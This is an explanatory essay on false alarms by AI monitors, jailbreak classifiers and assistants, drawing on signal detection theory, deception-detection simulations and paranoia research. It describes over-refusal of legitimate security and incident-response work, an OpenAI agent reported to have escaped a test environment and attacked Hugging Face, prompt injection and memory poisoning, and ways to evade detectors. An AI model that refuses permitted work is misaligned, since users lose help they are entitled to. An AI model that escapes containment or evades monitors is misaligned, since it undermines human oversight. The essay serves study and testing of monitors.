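# The cost of overly suspicious AI monitors and assistants

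## Suspicion, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Companies that run AI systems increasingly use AI to judge when somebody is trying to misuse them. Some software screens the questions people send to chatbots, and other software reviews the work of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. The chatbot itself also has to judge how far to trust its user. These systems can make two kinds of error. They can let harmful requests through, which gets most of the attention, or they can be too suspicious, turning away people with ordinary reasons for asking and stopping useful work. How suspicious a system should be depends partly on the evidence and partly on how much harm each kind of error does. Engineers and psychologists have had mathematics for this problem since the mid-twentieth century.

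### One request, two senders

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to explain how an attacker would exploit a publicly known flaw in a web server and to write a short working demonstration.

An engineer who runs that server has good reason to ask. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on AI refusals in security work, cites Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, who explains that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. An attacker may have no way to reach the flaw, or it may depend on a rare configuration. Once a patch exists, the engineer needs the same demonstration again to check that the patch works. A criminal wants the demonstration too, and can ask for it in the same words.

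A rule based only on a message's wording must give the engineer and the criminal the same reply, so it either helps the criminal or refuses the engineer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its assistant Claude should behave, recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the best reply to all of them. The reply then becomes a policy. Anthropic accepts that Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million could do harm with the help, because the tasks are so dangerous, and that other tasks are fine even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little. It chooses these policies knowing that the first refuses harmless senders and the second helps malicious ones.

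More evidence helps, such as proof that the engineer owns the server. But evidence is rarely conclusive and liars can fake much of it, so some errors remain. Flagging a harmless case is a false alarm, or false positive, and failing to flag a harmful one is a miss, or false negative. The false alarm that chatbot users know best is over-refusal, in which the assistant refuses a harmless and permitted request.

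False alarms of this sort are easy to find in security work. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for weaknesses in the engineer's own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards halted the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a more serious case. While investigating a break-in, the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, sent the intruder's commands to commercial AI models for analysis. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because, in the company's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on their own machines.

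### Where AI systems exercise suspicion

A jailbreak is an input built to make a model give help that its rules forbid. Many developers use a jailbreak classifier to screen the assistant's requests and answers for forbidden content, which it can block. The classifier is either a separate model or a probe, a small detector that reads the assistant's internal activity. It typically produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks. The engineer's request is likely to score fairly high because it shares most of its vocabulary with an attack.

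An agent monitor reviews an AI agent's actions and can allow them, block them or escalate them to a person. If an agent assigned to summarise a mailbox starts forwarding messages to an unknown address, it may have encountered a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material the agent reads to divert it from its user's task. The user may also have asked for the forwarding earlier. During the break-in, Hugging Face had a system similar to an agent monitor, in which language models sorted through the company's security data and correctly picked out the signals that exposed the intruder. The intruder was itself an AI agent, an OpenAI model that had broken out of a test environment, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026).

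An assistant also judges the user it is answering, usually with no way to check what that person claims. Anthropic wants Claude to consider unverified reasons, since they can make an innocent reading more or less likely, and it counts needlessly assuming bad intent as a fault. It also tells Claude never to regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. Nobody sets a numerical threshold for this suspicion, but the model's behaviour implies one, which researchers can estimate by counting refusals.

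A single request may have to pass more than one of these checks, and the false alarms add up. If three checks each independently flagged 2% of harmless requests, nearly 6% of harmless requests would be flagged at least once. Anthropic sensibly concludes from this layering that Claude need not act as though it were the last line of defence.

### Two overlapping curves

Signal detection theory describes all three kinds of check. It grew out of radar, where operators had to tell the echo of an aircraft from random noise. Anderson (2015), in *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*, dates the theory to radar researchers of the early 1950s and describes how quickly cognitive scientists adapted it to human decisions.

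A detector might give every request a suspicion score. Most harmless requests score near a typical value, a few score very low, and a few score high because they mention malware or poison. A chart of how many harmless requests get each score looks roughly like a bell. Harmful requests form a second bell at higher scores, which partly overlaps the first. The engineer's request falls in the overlap.

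The threshold is a vertical line through this picture, and the detector flags every case to the right of it. Four outcomes are possible.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful case | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless case | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the detector lets pass, and the hit rate is the share it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Each rate is calculated from only harmful or only harmless cases, so none of them depends on how common harmful cases are.

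Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two bells in standard deviations. If both bells are normal curves of equal width, anyone can calculate it from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A detector with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. The next table centres the bell curve for harmless cases at zero and shows what happens as the threshold moves to the right.

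| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate if d′ = 2 | Miss rate if d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 84% | 50% |

False alarms fall and misses rise as you go down each column. In each row, the better detector has fewer misses than the weaker one, with no increase in false alarms.

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing, and ends in the top right, where it flags everything. A detector with a d′ of zero runs along the diagonal and does no better than chance. The larger d′ is, the more the curve bows towards the top left corner, where there would be no errors. People often summarise the curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a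 randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This is about 0.92 for a d′ of 2 and 0.98 for a d′ of 3. Because the area averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would use, a large area does not guarantee tolerable error rates at the threshold in use.

Real scores may not form bell curves of equal width, and when they don't, d′ is only a rough summary. An attacker who can keep trying will also look for wordings that score low, which shifts the harmful curve to the left and reduces sensitivity even though the detector hasn't changed.

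### A poor detector or a badly placed threshold

Two detectors can make the same number of errors and need opposite corrections. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of whether language models know when to call a tool. ("Criterion" is the psychologists' word for a threshold.) The models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, and were about equally good at telling cases that needed the tool from cases that didn't. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. Gemma should call the tool more often and Phi less often, which can't be seen from their balanced accuracy alone.

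The same confusion is possible with refusals. If a new version of an assistant refuses more harmful requests, it may have become better at recognising them, or it may just be refusing more requests of every kind. To separate these explanations, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under 72 different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. Some prompts told the model to prioritise answering and others to prioritise refusing. Their wording was vague, explicit, or explicit with a rule for doubtful cases.

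The prompts mostly moved the threshold. All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts than under the answering prompts. As the instructions became more explicit, the average threshold fell from 0.51 to 0.36 standard deviations above the midpoint between the two bell curves, while average d′ hardly changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. A model with exactly those averages would miss about 20% of unsafe requests instead of 25%, and refuse about 5.8% of safe ones instead of 4.6%. A developer who looked only at the unsafe requests would mistake the lower threshold for a better ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

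The choice of model mattered far more for sensitivity. Among the ten openly available models, all tested on the same 850 requests, average d′ ranged from about 1 to about 3. Gupta and Tanwisuth also tested three leading commercial models, but on only 28 to 30 requests each, too few to rank them. A small language model labelled the responses, and a human checker agreed with 69% of the final labels in a sample, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain. The main pattern held when the researchers reran the analysis on smaller matched sets of requests.

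Moving a threshold is easier than raising sensitivity (d′). Dong and colleagues shifted the threshold in four models by training each on the outputs of a copy whose internal activity they had nudged towards acting, and sensitivity did not change significantly. Raising sensitivity takes better training or better evidence, such as reliable information about who is asking. An operator who adjusts only the threshold of a poor detector will alternate between complaints about refusals and complaints about misuse.

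To tell whether a model is bad at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or merely too quick to refuse, we need to test it on both kinds. Much of the evidence on over-refusal covers only harmless requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive or uselessly general answers as refusals. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. Every request was legitimate, so 12.2% is a false-alarm rate, and a worrying one. But without requests from attackers, we cannot calculate a miss rate or d′, so we cannot tell from this figure alone which problem the models had.

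### Base rates, priors and Bayes' rule

The two bell curves don't show how common harmful cases are. The base rate is the share of cases a detector sees that are actually harmful. The prior is the detector's assumption about that share before it examines the evidence. The prior should match the base rate, but often nobody knows whether it does.

Bayes' rule shows how to combine a prior with evidence. It is simplest in odds, where one harmful case for every 999 harmless ones is odds of 1 to 999:

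odds of harm after the evidence = odds of harm before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears in harmful cases than in harmless ones. When the evidence is a flag, this is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The detector with a d′ of 2 and its threshold at 2 flags 50% of harmful cases and 2.3% of harmless ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 22.

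If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a flag raises the odds that a request is harmful from 1:999 to 22:999, a probability of roughly 2%. This is the detector's precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and it means that about 98 of every 100 people flagged are innocent. A reviewer who wrongly assumes that one request in ten is harmful would think the same flag raises the odds from 1:9 to 22:9, a probability of 71%, and would conclude that the sender is probably guilty.

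An inflated prior can produce confident accusations from sound evidence. It also acts like a lowered threshold. If a detector flags a case once the probability of harm passes a fixed level, a higher prior means it needs less evidence to reach that level. Someone who sees only the detector's decisions cannot tell whether the prior or the threshold is at fault. The right threshold depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does.

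### What "paranoid" means here

Psychologists typically define paranoia as an unfounded belief that others intend to harm you, and *Manipulating self and other schemas to explore psychological processes* describes it as a continuum that extends into the general public. Some psychologists already explain paranoia in terms close to signal detection. *Paranoid thinking and perceived competitive intention*, which used economic games, argues that paranoid thinking reflects a lower default threshold for detecting social threats. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) designed a mechanism that lets an artificial agent notice when a cleverer opponent is deceiving it. They suggest that the human equivalent can become "maladaptively sensitive" and detect deception where there is none.

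Calling a monitor or an assistant "paranoid" means that it flags harmless cases much more often than the evidence, the base rate and the consequences of error can justify. The word doesn't imply that the machine is ill or afraid, and it isn't meant to disparage people who live with paranoia. A large number of alarms doesn't prove that a system is paranoid. *Are people noticing excessive mistrust in others* points out that wariness can be entirely justified in people, and a monitor on a service under heavy attack should likewise flag a great deal.

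## How a manipulation detector becomes paranoid

A clever enough opponent can deceive a player in ways the player cannot work out. Alon and colleagues designed their deception detector for such a player. When the player sees behaviour that fits no kind of opponent it knows, it stops cooperating. This can protect it from a cheat, but it can also end a profitable relationship with an honest partner, and they simulated both cases. Psychologists have looked for similar errors in people with paranoid thoughts, using games played for a few pence and decks of cards that keep changing.

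### A sender that poses as random

The main test is an ultimatum game that two computer programs play for 12 rounds. In each round the sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise neither gets anything.

The receiver knows of two kinds of sender. A random sender picks every offer by chance and ignores refusals. A bargaining sender opens close to zero, raises its offer after a refusal and lowers it after an acceptance, and never goes above a certain limit. The receiver uses Bayes' rule to work out which kind it faces. It should refuse a bargaining sender's first offers to push later ones up, but it should accept whatever a random sender offers, because refusing loses that money without raising later offers.

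The deceiver is a sender that the receiver has no model of. The deceiver can simulate the receiver's reasoning, so it opens with a fairly high offer, which a bargaining sender would almost never make. The receiver concludes that the sender is random. The deceiver then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them.

A long run of low offers doesn't change the receiver's conclusion that the sender is random. A random sender is equally likely to make any of 11 possible offers, so it produces a particular run of 12 low offers exactly as often as any other sequence of 12. Bayes' rule only compares the explanations on the receiver's list, and the opening offer has all but eliminated the bargaining sender. The receiver therefore concludes that the sender is random, however badly that fits, because no other explanation is left. On average, the deceiver kept between 40% and 70% more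 than the receiver expected, depending on how much the deceiver insisted on keeping.

A receiver that reasoned one step further could see through this trick. But in this framework, no player can correctly model an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does, so a sender that reasoned even further could deceive that receiver too.

### Two checks and a permanent refusal

Alon and colleagues let the receiver check whether any explanation on its list fits at all. They call the result the ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph). An IPOMDP, or "interactive partially observable Markov decision process", is a standard way to model a player who is unsure what the other players want and believe.

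The receiver simulates many games against each kind of sender it knows and compares them with the real game in two ways. The first check, which has a setting called δ (delta), compares the patterns of offers. The receiver compresses the real and simulated sequences of offers with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress well, so if the real one shrinks much more than the simulated ones, it is too repetitive to be typical of that kind of sender. The second check, which has a setting called ω (omega), compares the receiver's total earnings so far with its totals in the simulated games.

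A type of sender stays on the list only while it passes both checks. The receiver never restores a type that fails, because Alon and colleagues assume that senders do not change type during a game. When the list is empty, the receiver refuses every remaining offer, even though each refusal costs it money. Game theorists call this policy a grim trigger. It works as a threat because a deceiver that can simulate the receiver can foresee the refusals and has a reason to offer more.

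A rough calculation shows why the earnings check works but needs time. Suppose the deceiver offers 0.3 in the first round and 0.1 in every later one. After three rounds the receiver has 0.5 units, compared with the 1.5 it would expect from a random sender, but about 4% of random senders would give that little or less. After 12 rounds it has 1.4 units instead of the expected 6, and only about three random senders in a million would give so little. A receiver that acts after three rounds loses less to the deceiver but also leaves some honest partners.

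With both checks running, the deceiver still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total plausible. In the example Alon and colleagues describe in most detail, the ratio of the deceiver's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

The lower ratio is fairer, but the receiver did not always earn more. Under some settings, it earned less than half of what it would have earned by letting the deceiver cheat it. The greedier of the two deceivers traded only when the settings were loose, and without a deal neither side earned anything. The less greedy one worked out how far it could go without setting off an alarm and adjusted its offers accordingly.

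### What tight settings do to an honest partner

The tighter the settings, the closer behaviour must be to typical to be accepted. Alon and colleagues tested every combination of five δ values and five ω values against both the deceivers and a sender that really was random.

With tight settings, the receiver wrongly concluded that the random sender was not random and refused to deal with it. The threat achieved nothing, because a random sender does not respond to refusals. A random sender offers an average of 0.5 units per round, so a receiver that accepts everything expects to earn 6 units over the game. A false alarm after the fourth round costs the receiver 4 of those 6 units, and the innocent sender loses just as much.

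Such alarms are more common than one would expect from the settings. Suppose the receiver tolerates any total within the middle 95% of its simulated totals. A random sender fails the earnings check at most about 5% of the time in any one round. But the receiver checks after every round and never restores a type it has ruled out, so a single failure is enough to exclude the random type. Over 12 rounds, a random sender fails at least once in roughly 15% of games, and the check on the pattern of offers adds more failures. By then its erratic offers will usually have ruled out the bargaining types as well, which leaves the list empty.

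The earnings check also fails when the receiver earns more than it expected, so a detector with this design can break off relations with someone for being too generous. Alon and colleagues note that a designer could make the check react only to low earnings, but add that generosity may be part of a longer deception.

Tuning the settings is hard because the designer can estimate false alarms but not misses, a problem that real monitors share. The designer can simulate the known, innocent types and choose a δ that rarely flags them. But the deceiver is by definition missing from the receiver's models, so the designer has to guess how many deceivers a tight setting will catch. Alon and colleagues found no setting that was best against both deceivers and the random sender.

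Much of the damage comes from how the receiver responds to the alarm. Alon and colleagues also simulated a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The alarmed player switched to the move that limits its worst possible loss, and both players ended with equal payoffs. For the ultimatum game, they suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, so that an innocent slip does not lead to permanent retaliation.

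Alon and colleagues suggest that people's own detectors can be oversensitive. If so, someone with too narrow a sense of normal behaviour would keep feeling that something was wrong, and might conclude that others were being deceitful without any elaborate theory of what they were thinking. This is plausible, but they tested it only on simulated players.

### Seeing harm where others see self-interest

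In most of the experiments on people, participants judge someone's motives from an ambiguous act. Barnby, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent*, used the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say. They analysed data from 1,754 people in the UK who reported no history of mental illness. Each participant had filled in a questionnaire about paranoid thoughts at least a week earlier.

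Participants played 18 rounds, six with each of three partners. In each round the participant had 10p, and the partner took either half or all of it. One partner always took half, one always took everything, and one was equally likely to do either. After every round the participant rated, from 1 to 100, how strongly the partner had wanted to earn more and how strongly the partner had wanted to reduce the participant's payment. Either greed or spite could explain taking all 10p, so the two ratings show which explanation the participant preferred.

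People with higher paranoia scores saw more harmful intent in their partner but no more self-interest. The partner's conduct affected the ratings more than the participant's paranoia did, so the more paranoid participants were still responding to what their partner did. Barnby and colleagues then fitted a mathematical model to the ratings and used it to generate simulated participants. The more paranoid simulated participants saw more harmful intent whether the partner was fair, unfair or in between.

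In the model, more paranoid participants also seemed less certain that a partner's actions reflected the partner's motives, which may explain why fair treatment did not reassure them. In Bayesian terms, each action had a likelihood ratio closer to 1, so they learned less from it. Suppose two people each think there is a 20% chance that a partner is hostile, and the partner then splits the money fairly. If the first person thinks a friendly partner is four times as likely to do this as a hostile one, their estimate falls to about 6%. If the second thinks a friendly partner is one and a half times as likely to do it, their estimate falls only to about 14%. After three fair rounds, the first person's estimate is below 1%, while the second's is still about 7%.

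This part is somewhat uncertain, because the experiment could not distinguish participants who expected erratic partners from those who gave erratic ratings. The model also fitted the more paranoid participants less well.

In *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia*, Barnby, Mehta and Moutoussis (2022) had 693 people play 20 rounds with a partner who switched after ten rounds from mostly fair to mostly unfair, or the reverse. More paranoid participants began with a stronger expectation of harmful intent, but not of self-interest. After the switch, they revised their ratings of harmful intent less than other participants did. They tended to explain the new behaviour by changing their opinion of the partner's selfishness rather than malice.

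These effects are small. The association between paranoia and the initial expectation of harm was 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect match, so many people with high paranoia scores judged their partners much as everyone else did. But the effects are in the same direction as the 2020 results, and the sample was large.

Barnby and colleagues model this expectation as an inflated prior. *Paranoid thinking and perceived competitive intention* describes it instead as a low threshold. In that paper's economic game, participants who were more paranoid were readier to suspect that a partner wanted to put them at a disadvantage, even when doing so would have cost the partner money and a rational partner therefore had no reason to try. Either description fits the participants' ratings, because ratings, like a detector's decisions, don't show whether the cause is a high prior or a low threshold.

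### Expecting the world to change

In *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating*, Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues (2020) used a task that involved no other people. Participants chose repeatedly among three decks of cards, which won 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. Once a participant had picked the best deck in nine out of ten consecutive turns, the decks swapped their odds. Halfway through, the computer changed the odds to 80%, 40% and 20% without telling them, which made the best deck harder to find. To play well, participants had to distinguish an unlucky card from a real change in the decks.

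Reed and colleagues tested 32 people in the laboratory and 307 online across four versions of the task. The more paranoid participants were more likely to switch decks after a win. In the online version that copied the laboratory task, they switched after 13% of wins in the first half and 12% in the second, compared with 4% and 2% for everyone else. They were no more likely than others to switch after a loss. Online, they also earned fewer points.

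Reed and colleagues fitted a model to explain the switching, separating participants' beliefs about each deck's value from their beliefs about how often the decks change. The more paranoid participants expected more change from the start, reacted more strongly when they thought a change had happened, and were slower to learn how often changes really occurred. These differences showed up mainly in the version where the odds went from easy to hard partway through. In the versions with stable odds, the two groups looked much the same.

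Reed and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on rats, in which seven received methamphetamine, a drug that often causes paranoia in people. The rats chose among three holes that delivered sugar pellets with different probabilities. After the drug, they behaved as if they expected more change, as the paranoid participants had. Rats cannot report paranoid beliefs, so this is evidence about learning and only indirectly about paranoia.

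An AI monitor that expects constant change would place little trust in an agent, even after a long clean record. Suppose the monitor assumes a 1% chance, at every step, that somebody has just hijacked the agent. After a thousand harmless actions, the monitor would still assign at least a 1% probability to a hijack at the next step. A suspicious sign that is 22 times as likely from a hijacked agent as from a normal one would raise a 1% probability to 18%. If the monitor assumed one chance in 10,000, the same sign would raise the probability to only about 0.2%.

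The newest evidence supports some of these findings and weakens others. *Excessive Switching in OCD and Paranoia Arises From Different Deficits in Belief-Updating* (Freeland, Suthaharan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed card-deck results from 403 people who had also answered questions about obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). More paranoid people again switched decks more often after wins and were slower to learn how often the decks change. But expecting the decks to change was at least as closely linked to OCD symptoms as to paranoia. The link between paranoia and stronger reactions to apparent changes, one of the clearest results in 2020, did not appear.

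That leaves slow learning about change as the main feature that separated paranoia from OCD, but it is also the feature the model measures least reliably. When Freeland and colleagues tried to recover known values from artificial data, the recovered values for this feature correlated with the true ones at only 0.45, compared with at least 0.74 for the other features. The participants had also played between March and the middle of 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. *Tracking and changing beliefs during social interaction* (Pott and Schilbach, 2022) describes evidence from that period that people became more paranoid and revised their beliefs more erratically.

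### Three rival explanations

Explanations of paranoia include oversensitive anomaly detection, faulty learning about change, and too much reasoning about other people's minds. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the third with the example of waving to a friend who does not wave back. The friend probably didn't see you, but you could decide that they saw you and chose to ignore you, or even that they had followed you there to snub you.

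They simulated this error in the same ultimatum game, with a receiver clever enough to expect deceivers to pose as random senders. That receiver did well against a real deceiver, but it needed five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, while a simpler receiver needed two. Suspicious judges face this problem in general, because innocent behaviour is weaker evidence of innocence when deceivers can imitate it well.

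The clever receiver did worse against a simple bargaining sender. The sender's low offers did not look like a deceiver's, so the receiver concluded that they were random and accepted them. It never learned that refusing would have brought a better offer, much as a monitor that blocks a harmless request gets no evidence of its mistake. Alon and colleagues compare this to paranoid beliefs, which survive because people avoid whatever might disprove them. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because this receiver lost out by being too passive and accused nobody.

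Complicated reasoning alone was not enough to produce the error. When Alon and colleagues made all the players' choices noisier, the clever receiver attributed a random sender's erratic offers to harmless noise. They conclude that the error requires both behaviour that is hard to interpret and an assumption that the behaviour is intentional.

Studies of people give this explanation mixed support. Pott and Schilbach describe an experiment from their own laboratory in which participants bet on cards while a face on the screen looked towards one of the cards. Patients with schizophrenia or borderline personality disorder relied on the gaze more than healthy participants did, and they did worse because the gaze was the less stable guide. That fits a tendency to read too much into social signals. But *How does insecure attachment lead to paranoia?*, a systematic review, found that the few studies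 to test directly for a link between paranoia and reasoning about other minds had seen none, though they were too small to settle the question.

Faulty learning has the best experimental support, because it predicts errors with cards as well as with people, and researchers have repeatedly found such errors. But it doesn't explain why the errors favour malice. If paranoid people simply learned badly, they should misjudge selfishness as much as harmful intent, but in both dictator-game studies the more paranoid participants differed in how they judged harmful intent. The 2022 study is especially useful because the same 693 people also did a card task. The more paranoid among them chose cards more erratically, but with human partners their beliefs about harm in particular were unusually strong and slow to change. Barnby and colleagues suggest that a general uncertainty about the world affects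 social judgments unevenly. This seems to me the best reading of the results so far, though it describes the pattern more than it explains it.

None of these studies tested anomaly detection on people, so it has the least evidence behind it. If paranoid people have too narrow a sense of normal behaviour, unexpected kindness should bother them as well as unexpected meanness, and this prediction would be worth testing.

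More than one explanation could be right, perhaps for different people. The research comes largely from two overlapping groups, so independent replications would help. Joseph Barnby co-wrote both dictator-game studies and both sets of ultimatum-game simulations, and Philip Corlett co-wrote both card-deck papers that attribute paranoia to faulty learning.

### Where the comparison with machines fails

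The causes of paranoia in people don't apply to classifiers. *A counterweight model for understanding and treating persecutory delusions* describes a study by Freeman and Loe of 22 possible causes, all of which were associated with paranoia. Thirteen of them together explained two thirds of the variation in paranoia between people, including worry, discrimination, alcohol use and a lack of social support.

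A machine's suspicion comes from its training, its instructions and the threshold that somebody chose for it. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses 1,000 examples written to train a language model to pick paranoid responses to everyday events. In one example, a neighbour looks at your house, and the paranoid response is that the neighbour is monitoring you and you must close the blinds. A developer who found examples like this in a training set could delete them and retrain the model.

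A false alarm also harms different people in each case. The receiver in the ultimatum game loses money whenever it wrongly refuses an offer, and a paranoid person may lose a friend. When a jailbreak classifier blocks a harmless request, it harms the user, and that harm won't affect the classifier's behavior unless its developer penalizes false alarms.

The simulated receiver could simulate every kind of innocent sender exactly and any number of times, which no real monitor can do. Real users are much more varied, and a developer has only a sample of what they do. A narrow view of normal behaviour is therefore a more serious risk for a monitor than it was in the game.

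Mistaken suspicion is easier to study in a monitor than in a person. Nobody knows what the partners in the dictator games intended, so we know that more paranoid participants saw more malice, but not how often they were wrong. A tester can give a monitor cases whose correct answers are already known, repeat them with one detail changed, and use a fresh copy of the monitor each time.

### Four faults to test for

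Several specific faults carry over from this research to manipulation detectors. Too much reasoning about deception corresponds to an inflated prior, where the detector treats a clever trick as a likely explanation of ordinary behaviour. Oversensitive anomaly detection corresponds to too narrow a view of what harmless users do. Faulty learning can appear as an over-reaction to the latest evidence, though the 2026 results make this the least certain of the human parallels. The grim trigger adds a fourth fault, a verdict that no later evidence can reverse.

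The tests below work best on a detector that reports a probability of harm. Many detectors report only a score or a decision. A score is usually enough to compare two versions of the same case, but a tester can't check for an inflated prior without knowing what probability each score represents. The order test also needs care, because the order of events sometimes carries real information. For example, an agent that forwards a password after reading a stranger's email is more worrying than one that forwards it before.

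| Fault | Where it appears in the research | How to test a machine for it |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated prior | Barnby and colleagues found that more paranoid people began with a stronger expectation of harmful intent. | Take a representative sample of cases with known answers. Compare the detector's average estimated probability of harm with the true share of harmful cases. |
| Too narrow a view of normal behaviour | With tight settings, the receiver designed by Alon and colleagues refused to deal with a truly random sender. | Collect harmless cases that are unusual, such as rare languages or unfamiliar tools. Compare their false-alarm rate with the rate for ordinary harmless cases. |
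| Over-reaction to the latest evidence | Reed and colleagues found that more paranoid people more often abandoned a deck that had just won. | Put one ambiguous event at the end of a long harmless record, then move it to the beginning. If the order carries no information, the estimate should stay the same. |
| Verdicts that cannot be reversed | The receiver never returns a type of sender to its list, whatever happens later. | Trigger an alarm with misleading evidence, then supply proof of innocence. Compare the final estimate with that of a fresh copy that sees all the evidence at once. |

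## Measuring how often a monitor is wrong

To estimate a monitor's error rates, a developer needs cases already known to be harmless or harmful. The developer runs the monitor on both kinds and saves the score for each case instead of a verdict. Before choosing a threshold, the developer can then calculate what share of harmless cases the monitor would flag and what share of harmful ones it would miss at each possible setting. These rates apply only to cases like the ones tested.

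### Three sources of harmless cases

A monitor's false-alarm rate depends on where the harmless cases come from: ordinary traffic, requests written or chosen because they look dangerous, or appeals by users whose requests the monitor flagged.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a prompt-injection detector and ran it at one threshold on several kinds of harmless prompt. The detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary prompts, 31% of prompts on security and related topics from public collections, and 48% of prompts written to resemble attacks. A developer needs to know a service's mix of requests to predict the rate there. If 5% of a service's harmless requests were like the security prompts and the rest were ordinary, this detector would flag about 2.7% of all its harmless requests.

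A higher threshold would not have solved the problem. In one training run, the detector scored about a third of the harmless prompts that looked dangerous above 0.9, and nearly all the others below 0.1.

Appeals can reveal some of a monitor's mistakes, but they can't establish how many it makes. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 requests, 50 users appeal, and reviewers find that 40 of the 50 requests were harmless. The monitor was wrong in 80% of the appeals, but the total number of false alarms could be anywhere from 40 to 990, because nobody has reviewed the other 950 flags. The 80% figure may not hold for those flags, since many innocent users won't bother to appeal and some guilty ones will. Successful appeals are also an unfair test for comparing a new version of the monitor with the old one. The old version wrongly flagged every one of those requests, so the new version will almost certainly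 do better on them, even if it makes just as many mistakes elsewhere.

The ordinary traffic used in a test must also be the kind the monitor will screen. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested detectors that check what an agent's tools return, such as a bank record or a calendar entry. To get results certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 simulated office, travel and banking tasks with no attacker present. One popular detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30% of these tool results. Since one flag can halt a task, it would have stopped 69% of them. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password update.

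*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrects a similar mistake in its first version, which measured false alarms on sessions where an attacker had poisoned the agent's memory but the agent had leaked nothing. On ordinary sessions, the detector flagged any agent that looked something up in its memory and then sent an email, which many harmless tasks require.

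### Test sets for over-refusal

Most over-refusal test sets consist of harmless requests that look dangerous. Two sets from 2024, XSTest and OR-Bench, established the pattern. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, according to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama 2 refused, saying it could not help harm "any living being, including a Python process". OR-Bench has many more borderline prompts, on subjects such as persuasion and political disagreement.

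The easiest way to score the answers is to search for stock phrases such as "I cannot". *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that this is unreliable. Phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% when language models judged the whole answers, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal and then answers anyway. Claude Opus 5 refuses in a more conversational style, and its refusal rate was 7.0% by phrase matching but 11.5% according to the language model judges.

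Language models are fairly consistent judges of refusals. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two language models label the answers of 21 open models, and the over-refusal rates based on the two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.99. Models that refused more harmless requests were no less likely to give harmful answers. Airavata, for example, refused 41% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and still gave harmful answers to 12% of the toxic ones.

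Even a simple refusal rate can have the wrong denominator. Every XSTest rate that Al Hasan and Biswas report matches a whole number of refusals out of 450, which suggests that they divided by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 safe ones. If so, Llama-3-8B refused 7.6% of the safe prompts, not the reported 4.2%.

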